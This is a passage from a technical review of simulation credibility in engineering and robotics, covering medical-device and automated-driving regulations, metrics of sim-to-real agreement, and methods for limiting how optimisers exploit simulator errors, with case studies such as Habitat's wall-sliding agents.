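ASME V&V 40, which the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published in 2018, covers simulations of medical devices. The developer first states the question to be answered and the simulation's exact role in answering it. The evidence required depends on the risk, which combines the simulation's influence on the decision with the harm that a wrong decision could cause. A simulation that supports a large laboratory test needs less evidence than one that replaces it.

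The evidence covers the code, the numerical error, the form of the model and its inputs, and the quality of the comparison experiments. Developers must also show that these experiments are relevant to the intended use, which would help with an optimised implant shaped very differently from those in the validation tests. But the standard's list of credibility factors does not include how the design came about or how many candidates a search rejected. The developer sets the goals and makes the case, and a regulator such as the US Food and Drug Administration judges it when the manufacturer applies for approval.

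### Automated driving in the European Union

The EU's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 governs the approval of fully automated vehicles and sets out how authorities assess the credibility of virtual tests. These tests may run entirely in software or include real parts. A hardware-in-the-loop test, for example, connects a real steering or braking unit to a simulated road, so the unit itself replaces some of the simulator's assumptions about it.

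The manufacturer has to compile a "simulation handbook" that explains the modelling assumptions and why the remaining difference from reality is acceptable. The manufacturer must document numerical errors, identify the most influential parameters, and compare the simulation with real measurements. It must also check the code against exact solutions where they apply, and explore the inputs widely enough to find combinations that make the simulation unstable or unrealistic. Where possible, it should compare different modelling approaches to estimate the uncertainty.

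The manufacturer chooses the validation scenarios and proposes the tolerances. The scenarios must be sufficient for the simulation to perform "in the same manner" outside them, which no finite set of tests can guarantee. The type-approval authority assesses the documents and may run physical tests of the complete simulation system, but the regulation does not require it to. The authority must not replace the manufacturer's judgement of the manufacturer's team's expertise with its own.

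The credibility assessment does not cover the case where a driving system was trained in the simulator being assessed. A manufacturer might use the same simulator, or two that share a traffic model, for both training and approval tests. If the simulated drivers always brake for a car that cuts in, training would reward aggressive merging, which would then appear safe in the virtual test. Aljalbout and colleagues list such exploitation of simulated human behaviour among the symptoms of the reality gap. An assessor could raise the problem under a clause on how strongly the simulated results influence the driving system, but the clause does not mention training.

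The regulation's main protection is that approval cannot be based on simulation alone. The authority must conduct or witness a minimum set of physical tests, including merging into an occupied lane and, for vehicles that park themselves, parking on level and sloping ground. These tests can expose a large error, but a few runs of each scenario would probably miss an exploit that causes trouble once in several thousand merges.

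*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended these rules in March 2026. It removed the annual limit of 1,500 vehicles per type for automated valet parking, added requirements and tests for that use, and left the credibility assessment unchanged.

### The new United Nations rules

The rules for driver assistance systems, in which a person remains responsible for the car, already include a separate annex on the credibility of virtual tests, according to the text on EUR-Lex. On 24 June 2026 the UN's vehicle standards forum adopted global rules for fully automated driving. The same requirements became part of two international agreements, AFP reported in The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. Countries in the 1958 agreement recognise each other's approvals. The United States, Canada and China belong only to the 1998 agreement, which does not provide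 for this.

GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises the official proposal, which combines virtual, track and real-world testing with a documented safety case and monitoring after the vehicles go on sale. Manufacturers must show that their virtual testing tools meet strict credibility criteria, according to WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Monitoring could reveal exploits that are too rare to show up in approval tests, but only after they have affected real traffic.

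The reports give different dates for when the rules take effect. WAM, the Emirati news agency, gave a date about a month after the vote, while an official of the responsible working party told AFP that he expected January 2027. The later date is more plausible for the 1958 agreement, because its members have six months to object to a new regulation. As of October 2026, then, the regulation has been adopted but is probably not yet in force under that agreement. None of these summaries mentions a separate rule for driving systems trained in the simulator that tests them, although the regulation's full text may contain one.

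## Do scores in a simulator predict scores in reality?

An audit examines a simulator's assumptions one at a time. Engineers can also test the whole simulator by running the same policies in it and in the real world, under matching conditions, and comparing the scores. These paired evaluations measure predictivity, which is how well simulator scores forecast real scores or the real ranking of policies.

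Predictivity differs from fidelity, which is how closely the simulator reproduces measured real behaviour. A simulator that overstates every policy's success rate by 20 percentage points has poor fidelity but still ranks the policies correctly. Another simulator might reproduce a robot arm's path to the millimetre and still rank policies badly because it gets the friction between gripper and object wrong. Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2020) argue in *Sim2Real Predictivity* that researchers should judge simulators mainly by predictivity rather than visual or physical realism.

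### Three measures of agreement

Suppose that n policies have scores sᵢ in simulation and rᵢ in reality, with averages s̄ and r̄. The sim-vs-real correlation coefficient (SRCC) of Kadian and colleagues is the Pearson correlation of these pairs:

SRCC = Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(rᵢ − r̄) / √[ Σ (sᵢ − s̄)² · Σ (rᵢ − r̄)² ]

It equals 1 if the pairs lie on a rising straight line and 0 if they show no linear relationship. Spearman's rank correlation ρ applies the same formula to the policies' ranks. If there are no ties, it simplifies to

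ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / [n(n² − 1)]

where dᵢ is the difference between a policy's rank in simulation and its rank in reality.

Rank correlation treats all swaps of neighbouring policies alike, whether the two differ by one percentage point or by forty. The developers of SIMPLER, a simulator for testing robot arms, therefore introduced the Mean Maximum Rank Violation (MMRV). For each pair of policies, let v(i, j) be the real difference |rᵢ − rⱼ| if the simulator puts the two in the wrong order, and 0 if it does not. Then

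MMRV = (1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ v(i, j)

This is the average, over all policies, of the worst mistake that involves each one. Lower is better. The three measures can disagree, as in this invented example:

| Policy | Real success | Simulator P | Simulator Q | Simulator R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 92% | 60% | 99% |
| B | 50% | 50% | 64% | 98% |
| C | 48% | 52% | 40% | 97% |
| D | 46% | 54% | 36% | 96% |
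| E | 10% | 12% | 20% | 95% |
| **Pearson** | | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| **Spearman** | | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| **MMRV** | | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0 |

P has a lower rank correlation than Q, but it only misorders policies B, C and D, which are almost equally good. Q ranks B above A, so a user who follows it loses 40 points. R ranks all five policies correctly, yet it predicts a 95% success rate for a policy that fails nine times in ten. A good value on any of these measures can help a team choose between policies, but it does not show whether the chosen policy is good enough to use.

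### The agents that slid along walls

A public navigation challenge in 2019 used Habitat, a simulator of indoor spaces. An agent starts in an unfamiliar place and must reach a point, given the point's distance and direction. It can move 0.25 m forward, turn, or stop, and it succeeds if it stops within 0.2 m of the goal. Kadian and colleagues asked whether agents that did better in this simulator would also do better on a real robot.

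They used LoCoBot, a small wheeled robot, in a room of 6.5 by 10 metres. They arranged cardboard obstacles in three layouts and scanned each layout with a 3D camera to make a simulated copy. Nine navigation models then drove five routes in each layout, three times each, in both the room and the copy. Of the 810 runs, the real half took about 40 hours and the simulated half took less than a minute.

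The researchers recorded the success rate and a measure of path efficiency called SPL (success weighted by path length):

SPL = (1/N) Σ Sᵢ ℓᵢ / max(pᵢ, ℓᵢ)

Here N is the number of runs, Sᵢ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, ℓᵢ is the length of the shortest possible path, and pᵢ is the length of the path the robot took.

Under the 2019 challenge settings, the correlation between simulation and reality was 0.603 for SPL and only 0.18 for success. Ranking the models by their SPL in simulation put 9 of the 36 pairs in the wrong order. All but one of the models succeeded almost every time in simulation, although their real success rates varied widely.

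One reason was that Habitat let agents slide along obstacles they drove into. Many simulators and video games do this because it makes movement smooth for a human player. For example, if an agent tries to move 0.25 m forward at 30° to a wall, and the simulator keeps the part of the motion that runs along the wall, the agent still advances 0.22 m.

The agents learned to cut corners by sliding. Habitat also measured each step as the straight line between its start and end, and near a corner that line can run through the wall. An agent could therefore earn credit for a shortcut that no robot could take. The real robot, LoCoBot, has bump sensors that make it stop on contact, so it cannot slide this way.

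| Camera input | Training | Simulated SPL, sliding on | Simulated SPL, sliding off | Real SPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | No sliding, half noise | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Depth | No sliding, full noise | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Depth | Sliding, no noise | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Estimated depth | No sliding, half noise | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| Estimated depth | No sliding, full noise | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
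| Estimated depth | Sliding, no noise | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.58 |
| Colour | No sliding, half noise | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Colour | No sliding, full noise | 0.69 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Colour | Sliding, no noise | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.61 |

*The nine models, from Kadian and colleagues. "Noise" is random error in the simulated robot's movements during training. Both simulated columns are without noise.*

Kadian and colleagues write that policies which rely on sliding "fail disastrously" in the real world, but in the table, the three models that trained with sliding averaged 0.61 on the real robot, compared with 0.55 for the other six. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sliding, because those six also trained with movement noise. An open room with a few boxes also offers few shortcuts that depend on sliding.

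The models' dependence on sliding is clearer in Habitat's scans of furnished homes and offices, where turning sliding off lowered simulated SPL by an average of 0.27 for the three models and 0.17 for the other six. Unequal losses like these make a ranking unreliable. In the scanned room, the estimated-depth model that trained with sliding ranked near the top with sliding on, but lost almost half its score with sliding off.

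### Tuning a simulator for correlation

The researchers then searched for the simulator settings that gave the highest correlation. They tried sliding on and off, each with eleven levels of movement noise. The search needed no new real runs, because the nine models and their real scores stayed the same.

The most predictive setting had no sliding and no noise. It raised the correlation for success from 0.18 to 0.844 and for SPL from 0.603 to 0.875, and reduced the number of wrongly ordered pairs from nine to five. No real robot moves exactly as commanded, so this setting was less realistic in this respect than some alternatives. Kadian and colleagues suggest that their noise model may not have matched the robot's real errors.

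The team chose the best of 22 settings by its performance on nine models and reported the result on the same nine. The optimiser's curse therefore applies to the correlation itself, which would probably be lower for new models. Nine models also give an imprecise estimate, with a standard 95% interval of about 0.41 to 0.97 for the correlation of 0.844 and about −0.55 to 0.75 for 0.18. The case for turning sliding off does not depend on these numbers, since LoCoBot does stop when it hits a wall, but no similar fact about the robot supports zero noise. To test zero noise, the team could have chosen the settings using some of the models and checked them on the rest.

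Scan quality also affected the correlation, which dropped by 23% when the researchers deleted 5% of the triangles that make up the scanned surfaces.

### Five systems on a low-cost arm

Most of the recent paired evaluations test robot arms that handle objects. The policies are often vision-language-action (VLA) models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. *SO-101 Bench* (Hickok, 2026) tested five systems on the SO-101, a 3D-printed arm that costs about $120 to $150 in parts. Four were VLA models, and the fifth was an agent that moves the arm with programs written by the language model GPT-6.1 Sol and grasps with Galaxea 0.5, one of the four VLA models.

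The four models learned their tasks from demonstrations in which people steered the simulated arm, and none of the systems had trained on data from Hickok's real arm. The tasks were to put objects in a bin, place one object next to another or between two others, and move an object in a given direction. Hickok reproduced 45 simulated layouts on a real table and ran every system on each layout once in simulation and once on the table.

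| System | Successes in simulation | Successes on the real arm | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol with Galaxea 0.5 | 38 | 29 | 20 |
| Galaxea 0.5 | 30 | 24 | 13 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 25 | 11 | 31 |
| π0.5 | 22 | 8 | 31 |
| MolmoAct2-SO101 | 11 | 7 | 9 |

*Out of 45 layouts, from Hickok.*

The simulator ranked the five systems correctly, so the rank correlation ρ is 1.00 and the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) is 0. The Pearson correlation is 0.90. But every system scored 9 to 31 points higher in simulation than in reality, and Hickok advises treating simulated success rates as an upper bound.

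The perfect ranking is partly due to luck. On the real arm, π0.5 beat MolmoAct2 by a single success, and chance could explain the agent's small lead over Galaxea 0.5. Hickok's 95% interval for MMRV reaches 0.169. ρ drops to 0.90 if a partly filled bin earns partial credit in the four-object tasks.

The sizes of the differences between systems did not transfer well. GR00T N1.7 led MolmoAct2 by 31 points in simulation and 9 on the real arm, while Galaxea 0.5 led GR00T N1.7 by 11 points in simulation and 29 on the real arm. A team using such a simulator to decide whether an improvement is worth its cost could badly misjudge it, even if the simulator ranked the systems perfectly.

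The simulator overestimates success partly because its bin was far heavier than the real plastic one. A trial fails if the bin moves more than half an inch (1.3 cm), so a clumsy arm could bump the heavier bin without failing. GR00T N1.7 put a single object in the bin in nine of nine simulated trials but only three of nine real ones. Hickok writes that the lighter bin largely explains the low real success rates on these tasks.

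The bin tasks cannot explain the whole gap between simulation and reality. Across all five systems, success fell from 67% in simulation to 40% in reality on the bin tasks, and from 49% to 32% on the tasks without a bin. Another possible cause is that Hickok shrank many of the larger objects in the simulator to between 0.7 and 0.9 of their real size, which may have made them easier to grasp.

The heavy bin is an idealisation that inflated the scores, but there is no sign that any system exploited it. The models learned by copying human demonstrations, and no search rewarded them for leaning on the bin.

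### Policies, tasks and training methods

Kadian and Hickok correlate scores across policies. The *X2Real Technical Report* (2026), from the robotics company X Square Robot, correlates them across tasks, so its correlations have a different meaning. The company trained one policy on real demonstrations and tested it on eight tasks, both on a real robot and in a simulated copy of the same booth. The correlation between simulated and real success was 0.96 over five general tasks, such as sorting fruit into a basket, and 0.74 over all eight, including three that need precise control. With partial credit for unfinished tasks, the figures were 0.99 and 0.84.

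These correlations show that tasks hard for this policy in reality were mostly hard for it in the simulator too. The test involved only one policy, so it can't establish whether a better policy would also score higher in the simulator.

X2Real also shows that a faithful simulator can predict real results poorly. The company had tuned the simulated arm until its path stayed within millimetres of the real arm's. Yet the policy placed a pair of glasses on a shelf in 70% of real trials and in none of the simulated ones. In the simulator, a bad placement could fold the legs of the glasses, and the policy could not recover from that. In another task, the policy put a spoon in a bowl in every real trial and in 80% of the simulated ones, but in simulation it often needed many attempts to pick the spoon up, a difference that success rates don't show.

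In both of these tasks the simulator underestimated real scores, whereas Hickok's simulator overestimated them. A plausible explanation is that policies do worse in settings unlike their training data. X Square Robot's policy had learned from real recordings, while Hickok's policies had learned in simulation before being tested on a real table.

Silwal, Yadav and colleagues (2023), in *What Do We Learn from a Large-Scale Study of Pre-Trained Visual Representations*, show how much it matters where a policy is trained. They compared five vision networks, each of which turns camera images into numbers that a small policy can use. For four arm and finger tasks, they trained one set of policies on simulated demonstrations and tested it in simulation, and trained another on real demonstrations and tested it on real robots. Each pair of scores therefore comes from the same vision network and task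 but from different policies.

Scores on an existing benchmark of 17 other simulated tasks had a correlation of −0.475 with the real results. Simulations built to match the real set-ups, with the same number of demonstrations, reached 0.895. Much of that correlation comes from differences between the tasks, since reaching a position is easier than opening a drawer in both simulation and reality. Subtracting each task's average from the published success rates lowers the correlation to about 0.66, which is the relevant figure for choosing a vision network for a given task.

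When Silwal and colleagues ran policies trained in simulation on real robots, most of them failed. With all five vision networks, policies that reached the target position in 80–97% of simulated trials never reached it on the real arm. The simulator could help people compare vision networks, but it did not predict how well policies trained in it would perform on real robots. The exception was a fifth task, in which a wheeled robot had to find the place shown in a photograph. The best policy for this task succeeded in 60% of simulated trials and 90% of real ones.

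### Improving the ranking of VLA models

In *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared three existing simulators with the same real robot. They ran five VLA models on nine tabletop tasks, with 1,115 real trials in total. They tested the models under standard conditions and with changes to the lighting and image quality, the positions of objects, the wording of the instruction, or the object itself.

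| Simulator | Average ρ | Average Pearson correlation | Average MMRV |
|---|---|---|---|
| REALM | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.030 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.060 |
| SIMPLER | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.128 |

*Agreement with the real ranking of five models, from Wang and colleagues. SIMPLER had no test with unfamiliar objects.*

SIMPLER's developers designed it to rank real policies, and it did so in their own tests. Hickok concluded from its weak result here that a simulator's validity does not carry over from one set-up to another. Averages can also hide large differences. VLA-Arena's ranking of the five models matched the real-world ranking perfectly when the wording changed, but had no correlation with it when the lighting or image quality changed.

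Wang and colleagues also checked whether the models failed for the same reasons in simulation as in reality. On the real robot, unfamiliar objects hurt performance most, followed by new positions, new wording, and changes to the image. REALM reproduced this order, but in VLA-Arena new positions hurt performance far more than unfamiliar objects did. The simulators that ranked the models more accurately also matched the pattern of failures more closely, although three simulators are too few to establish a rule.

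The researchers then improved REALM's ranking by giving each model some brief extra training on simulated demonstrations. A model trained on real images may do badly in a simulator simply because the rendered images look different from real ones, and this affects some models more than others. With ten demonstrations per task, the average ρ rose from 0.70 to 0.875 and MMRV halved to 0.015. Some models became worse at certain tasks, such as stacking cubes, even though their scores became more useful for comparison.

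Increasing this training to 20 demonstrations per task made the simulated pattern of failures match the real one less well than it did with no extra training. Wang and colleagues think the models had overfitted to individual tasks and no longer reacted normally to changes such as new wording.

The choice of ten demonstrations has the same weakness as the tuning of Habitat, because the team compared the options on the same five models and real results. Repeating the comparison with models that were not used to make the choice would be worthwhile.

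### Why a high correlation can fail for the next policy

Five policies can be ranked in 120 orders, so a simulator that ranked them at random would get the order exactly right once in 120 tries on average, and would reach a ρ of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time. The real ranking is also uncertain, because with 45 trials per policy, as in Hickok's study, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points.

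The spread of the policies matters as much as their number. Suppose that the real scores have a standard deviation of σ_r and that the simulator adds independent errors with a standard deviation of σ_e. The expected correlation is then roughly

r ≈ σ_r / √(σ_r² + σ_e²)

If σ_e is 5 points, the correlation is 0.97 among policies whose real scores vary by 20 points, 0.71 if they vary by 5, and 0.37 if they vary by 2. The same simulator can therefore work well for comparing very different systems but be almost useless for choosing between two versions of one policy, which is the choice developers face most often.

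Further training in the same simulator is a larger danger. The formula assumes that the errors are independent of the real scores, and an optimiser can break that assumption by favouring behaviour that the simulator scores too highly. For example, a hypothetical sixth system, added to Hickok's five and trained by reinforcement learning in the same simulator, might learn to steady its gripper against the bin, which is heavy in the simulator, and succeed in 43 of 45 simulated trials. On the real table, where the bin is light and slides away, it might succeed in only 5.

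| | Five real systems | With the invented sixth |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson | 0.90 | 0.35 |
| Spearman | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| MMRV | 0 | 0.29 |

The team could not have foreseen this from the first column before the real test. The simulator has not changed, but the new policy reaches a situation that the first five rarely entered. A team that picks the system with the highest simulated score would now deploy the worst of the six.

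Chen and colleagues' humanoid is a milder, real case, because the later policies' improvement did not show up in the original simulator's scores. A correlation measured on the early policies would have predicted the later policies' performance poorly.

The result therefore depends partly on how the tested policies were trained. Hickok's four models imitated people, so they had little opportunity to learn the simulator's errors. The nine Habitat models were each trained for 500 million steps of reinforcement learning to raise their simulated score, three of them with sliding switched on. A paired evaluation is more informative about future training if it includes policies that have already trained extensively in that simulator. A team that continues to train there needs to run its newest top scorers on the real robot and recalculate the correlation.

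## What can be done when the simulator cannot be made accurate enough?

Some errors remain even after the most careful audit, because an accurate model of flowing water or loose sand may be too slow for training, or a team may not have time to correct every error it knows about. The team can still use the simulator if it limits how much the search can gain from these errors. In the notation used earlier, J_sim(x) = J_real(x) + e(x), the error e(x) misleads an optimiser only when it differs between candidates.

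### Noise as a cover for errors

In the 1990s, evolutionary roboticists hoped that a controller that coped with random disturbances in simulation would also cope with the simulator's inaccuracies. Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey (1995) tested this in *Noise and The Reality Gap* using the Khepera, a small two-wheeled robot. They measured the noise in its sensors and motors, then evolved neural networks in simulators with no noise, the measured noise, and twice the measured noise. At each level they evolved five networks to avoid obstacles and five to drive towards a lamp, then compared how the networks behaved in simulation and on the real robot.

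| Noise in the simulator | Obstacle avoidance | Light seeking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 5.6 |
| As measured | 8.0 | 7.8 |
| Double | 6.8 | 5.4 |

*Average similarity of simulated and real behaviour, out of 10, from Jakobi and colleagues.*

The researchers awarded these marks by eye, and each average covers only five networks, so the individual networks are more informative. In the simulator, one network that evolved without noise turned exactly 90 degrees each time, so it could go round the arena indefinitely without a collision. The real robot never turned quite the same angle twice, and it ran into things because the network was blind on one side.

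Too much noise in the simulator also produced a network that relied on that noise. The network steered towards the lamp using a light sensor on each side, each driving the opposite wheel. When the robot faced the lamp, the two readings were too weak to drive both wheels at once. In the simulator, the doubled noise occasionally raised both readings enough to move the robot forwards. The real robot jittered from side to side, made very slow progress, and sometimes backed into the wall behind it.

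A rough calculation shows why doubling the noise mattered so much. Suppose each reading is two standard deviations of the real noise below the level it must reach. If the noise in the two readings is independent, both reach that level at once about once in 1,900 updates, or every three minutes at the simulator's ten updates a second. With doubled noise, the same gap is one standard deviation, and both reach the level about once in 40 updates, or every four seconds.

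### Minimal simulations

Two years later Jakobi (1997), in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope of Noise Hypothesis*, proposed a way to stop controllers from relying on such noise. The designer models a small "base set" of interactions between robot and world that the controller is supposed to use. Everything else in the simulation is an "implementation aspect", which the designer varies at random from trial to trial. The designer also varies the base set slightly, so that controllers learn to tolerate its inaccuracies.

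The variation has to happen between trials because a controller can rely on noise that is present in every trial as much as on any other feature. Suppose a sound strategy scores 60 points in every trial, while an exploit scores 100 when some false feature is present and nothing when it is absent. The exploit does better if the feature is always present, but averages only 50 if the feature appears in half the trials. At 70% it averages 70 and beats the sound strategy again, so a feature that allows a very high score has to be very unreliable. Scoring each controller by its worst trial would be stricter, but one unlucky trial could then eliminate a good controller.

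In Jakobi's first test, a Khepera robot had to drive down a corridor, pass a lamp on its left or right, and turn towards that side at a T-junction. The simulator had no T-junction. Its robot drove down one corridor until the program turned it by 90 degrees and placed it in the middle of another. That left a solid wall behind the robot where the real maze has an opening. For this stretch of wall, Jakobi made the infrared sensors return high values in some trials, low values in others and random values in the rest, so a controller that relied on those readings could not score well consistently. The simulator took about 300 lines of code and ran in four hours what would have taken 17 months on a real robot.

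The evolved network turned the right way in all 60 trials on the real robot. The trials used corridors 11, 18 and 23 cm wide, and the narrowest was outside the training range of 13 to 23 cm.

In the second test, a robot with a camera had to drive to a white triangle and ignore a white square, under lamps that flashed at different frequencies. Jakobi did not model the lighting and fixed only the ranges of brightness. In the simulator, a point on a black wall had a brightness from 0 to 13 and a point on a white shape had one from 14 to 15, but how the values arose within those ranges varied. Points on the floor or ceiling could have any brightness. The evolved network succeeded in 195 of 200 real trials. Earlier networks, evolved on the robot itself, had been about 80% reliable in constrained lighting and failed completely under the flashing lamps. Jakobi also used a different kind of network,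 so the improvement may not be due entirely to the simulator.

Each set of real trials tested a single network, so the results are strong evidence that those two networks transferred, but they do not show how often the method works. Changing the kind of network was also necessary, because the original kind repeatedly failed to evolve a reliable solution. With too much variation, the search can fail to find any solution that works.

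Jakobi hypothesises that, with enough variation in the right places, it does not matter how inaccurate or incomplete the simulator is. This requires the designer to find every feature a controller might use, which Jakobi calls the hardest part. For example, a designer who has not noticed that the simulated road is flat will not think to vary its height.

### Domain randomisation and the missing bump

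Domain randomisation varies physical parameters such as mass and friction during training. This can protect a policy against a wrong value in the simulator, provided that the real value lies within the training range. For example, the four-legged robot of Naik and colleagues fell on wet vinyl only when it used the policy trained at a single friction coefficient.

Randomising a parameter cannot restore an effect that the simulator lacks. Take the invented car again, with the score J = −a − 0.02m, and let the friction μ of the flat road vary from ice to dry asphalt. Nothing pushes the body up or down at any value of μ, so a is zero throughout and the average score is

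E_μ [ J ] = −0.02 m

The car without a suspension still scores 0 and the car with one still scores −1.2. Randomising the car's weight or engine power would not help either. Taking more samples only makes the optimiser choose the wrong answer more reliably.

Designers sometimes add random pushes to stand in for whatever the simulator leaves out, but in this case the pushes could make the problem worse. If they act on the roof, a car on springs bobs while a car without a suspension stays still, so the score would favour deleting the suspension even more strongly. To help, the pushes have to act where the missing effect acts, which here is under the wheels.

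The simulated road can be quite crude, though. Suppose it is a wave 5 m long whose amplitude varies at random between 0 and 1 cm, and the car drives at 20 m/s. The average peak acceleration is 3.2 m/s² without a suspension and 0.54 m/s² with one, so the scores become −3.2 and −1.7. The suspension scores higher whenever the average amplitude exceeds about 2.3 mm. No real road looks like this, but simulating it rewards the optimiser for keeping the springs. The designer would also have to vary the speed or the wavelength, because otherwise the optimiser would remove the damper.

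Wide ranges also have a price. Suppose that a robot must be able to stop within half a metre and cannot sense how slippery the floor is. Its highest safe speed is

v = √(2μgd)

which is 2.8 m/s for a friction coefficient of 0.8 and 1.4 m/s for 0.2. If training demands that the robot can always stop in time and includes the slippery floor, the robot will walk at half speed on every floor, even if it never meets a slippery one.

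In *Too Much of a Good Thing*, a position paper from the robot maker Apptronik and the University of Texas at Austin, Morgenstein, Masetty and colleagues (2026) say that domain randomisation has fallen out of use in favour of more rigorous measurement because of this conservatism. That overstates the decline, since Naik and colleagues published their results with randomised friction in the same year.

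### Staying where the simulator is trusted

Another option is to forbid the solutions for which nobody has checked the simulator. Suppose that measurements show an error of at most ε, in either direction, for every candidate in the validated region. If the optimiser searches only there, the inequality from the earlier section gives

J_real(x°) − J_real(x*) ≤ e(x*) − e(x°) ≤ 2ε

where x* is the winner and x° is now the best real candidate inside the region. The guarantee says nothing about better candidates outside it.

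That loss can be large. The invented walking robot had a real score of v − v²/2 at speed v, while its simulator rewarded v alone. With its speed capped at 0.2, the top of the validated region, the robot scores 0.18, which is better than the zero it would score at a speed of 2 but far below the 0.5 it could score at a speed of 1. More measurement can raise the real score even if nobody improves the simulator. If the team extended its measurements and the cap to 0.5, the score would roughly double, to 0.375.

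The simplest way to enforce the boundary is to limit the actions, as the frequency cap did for the robotic fish. But gentle actions can still lead to unfamiliar states, as when a robot picks up speed on a long slope. The designer can instead subtract a penalty from the reward near the boundary, as uncertainty penalties in learned simulators do, or end the run as soon as the policy crosses the boundary.

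Ending the run costs the policy all the reward it would have earned later. With a reward of 1 per step and a discount factor γ of 0.99, the rest of a long run is worth up to

1 / (1 − γ) = 100

points, so a false bonus of 20 in a forbidden state is not worth having. The sign of the ordinary reward matters, however. If every step costs points, ending the run early is a gain, and the policy will head for the forbidden state. Singh saw a related failure in a learned simulator whose penalty outweighed the reward for walking.

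*Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (Degrave, Felici and colleagues, 2022) describes policies that directly set the voltages of the magnetic coils in a tokamak, a ring-shaped machine that confines hot plasma with magnetic fields. The team knew that its simulator represented the plasma poorly in some states, so it designed the rewards to steer the policies away from those states and ended the simulated run when a policy entered one. It enforced operating limits, such as the maximum current in a coil, in the same way.

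The policies then controlled real plasma in the TCV tokamak in Switzerland and produced several target shapes, including elongated ones and a "snowflake". This is impressive evidence for the training method as a whole, but it does not show how much the avoidance contributed, because that would require a comparison with policies trained without it.

Avoiding the conditions where the simulator is wrong also requires someone to know what they are. Plasma physicists can often name the conditions in which their equations stop working. There is no such list for the flat-road simulator, and its car never enters a state that looks unusual.

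### Letting real trials guide the search

If nobody knows where the errors are, a few real trials can help to find them. Koos, Mouret and Doncieux (2013), in *The Transferability Approach*, built such trials into an evolutionary search. Their starting point was that high simulated scores and good transfer often conflict, so they made transfer a goal in its own right. The search works as follows:

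1. The team runs a controller on the real robot and measures the disparity D, which is how far its real behaviour departs from its simulated behaviour.
2. A simple model estimates the disparity D̂ of every other candidate from those already tested.
3. The search looks for candidates with a high simulated score and a low D̂, and keeps those that no other candidate beats on both.
4. From time to time the team tests another controller, one that behaves differently from those already tested, and updates the model.

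For step 2, an interpolation can give more weight to tested controllers that behave similarly:

D̂(x) = Σ wᵢDᵢ / Σ wᵢ, with wᵢ = 1/d(x, xᵢ)²

Here d is the distance between two behaviours in simulation. The search needs both goals because a robot that stands still behaves the same in simulation and in reality, so its disparity is nearly zero.

On the wavy road at 20 m/s, the car without a suspension has a simulated score of 0 and a disparity of 6.3 m/s², while the car with one has a score of −1.2 and a disparity of 1.1 m/s². Neither beats the other on both measures, so the search would keep both. The engineer would see that the car with the better score rides very differently on the real road than in simulation, even without knowing that the simulator leaves out bumps.

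Koos and colleagues tried the method on a navigation task with a small wheeled robot, the e-puck, and on a walking task with a four-legged robot with eight motors. In both cases, it took about ten experiments on the real robot to find effective controllers that transferred well. Jakobi's T-maze search, by comparison, used about three million simulated trials.

Ten trials cannot cover every way a robot might move, so D̂ has errors too, and the search favours candidates whose disparity D̂ underestimates. The optimiser's curse therefore affects D̂ as well, and the final choice still needs a test on the real robot. The method also cannot recover a good solution whose simulated score is far too low. If every gait with a high simulated score depends on false physics, the search can only find a gait that transfers well but performs poorly.

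Many recent methods use the real runs to correct the simulator. The ball-tossing robot of Luo and colleagues and the humanoid of Chen and colleagues, both described earlier, are encouraging examples. Both teams corrected a neural network, which can learn an effect that nobody has identified. Refitting the parameters of a physics engine has the same limit as randomising them, because neither can add an effect that the engine leaves out, such as a bump when the only parameter is friction.

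The form of the correction matters as well as the data. Suppose engineers drive only the car without a suspension on the real road, record an acceleration of 6.3 m/s², and add this amount to the simulated acceleration of every car. The simulator now predicts that car's acceleration exactly, but every car's score has fallen by the same amount, so the optimiser still removes the suspension. Driving a second car, with a suspension, would expose the mistake. The engineers could also expose it using only the first recording. A car without a suspension follows the road, so they could work out the height of the road from the car's movements and put that road under every simulated car.

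### When a cruder simulator works better

Adding realism can also make the result worse. In *Rethinking Sim2Real*, Truong, Rudolph and colleagues (2022) trained policies to guide four-legged robots through unfamiliar buildings with a depth camera. Once a second, the policy chose how fast the robot should move and turn. The cruder version of the simulator placed the robot where those speeds would take it. In the finer version, a walking controller turned those speeds into joint torques, and a physics engine calculated the movement of the legs 240 times a second.

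The team then tested the policies on Spot, a Boston Dynamics robot, in the furnished lobby of an office building. Each row of the table covers three policies on five routes.

| Training simulator | Success in simulation | Success on Spot | Near-collisions per run on Spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habitat, with leg physics | 60% | 40% | 41.2 |
| iGibson, with leg physics | 20% | about 67% | 12.9 |
| Habitat, without leg physics | 93% | 100% | 3.1 |

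*From Truong and colleagues. A near-collision means that the robot came within 20 cm of an obstacle.*

Each row has only fifteen runs, and runs by the same policy are not independent, but the difference between 40% and 100% is unlikely to be due to chance.

Truong and colleagues give two reasons. Spot has its own walking controller, whose workings Boston Dynamics does not publish, so the finer simulator had to use a different one. Policies trained with it adapted to leg movements that differ from Spot's. For instance, they kept to low speeds because the simulated robot could become unstable at high speeds. The policies also transferred poorly between simulators. One set, trained in Habitat with leg physics for a smaller robot, succeeded in 49.8% of runs there but only 22.3% in iGibson, although both simulators use the Bullet engine.

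The other reason is that the cruder simulator runs faster. In a comparison on the smaller robot, the policy got about 500 million steps of practice in three days in the cruder simulator, and about 50 million in seven days in the finer one. The tests on Spot don't show how much the extra practice and the mismatch of the legs each contributed. One way to find out would be to stop training in the cruder simulator after as many steps as in the finer one, and run that policy on Spot too.

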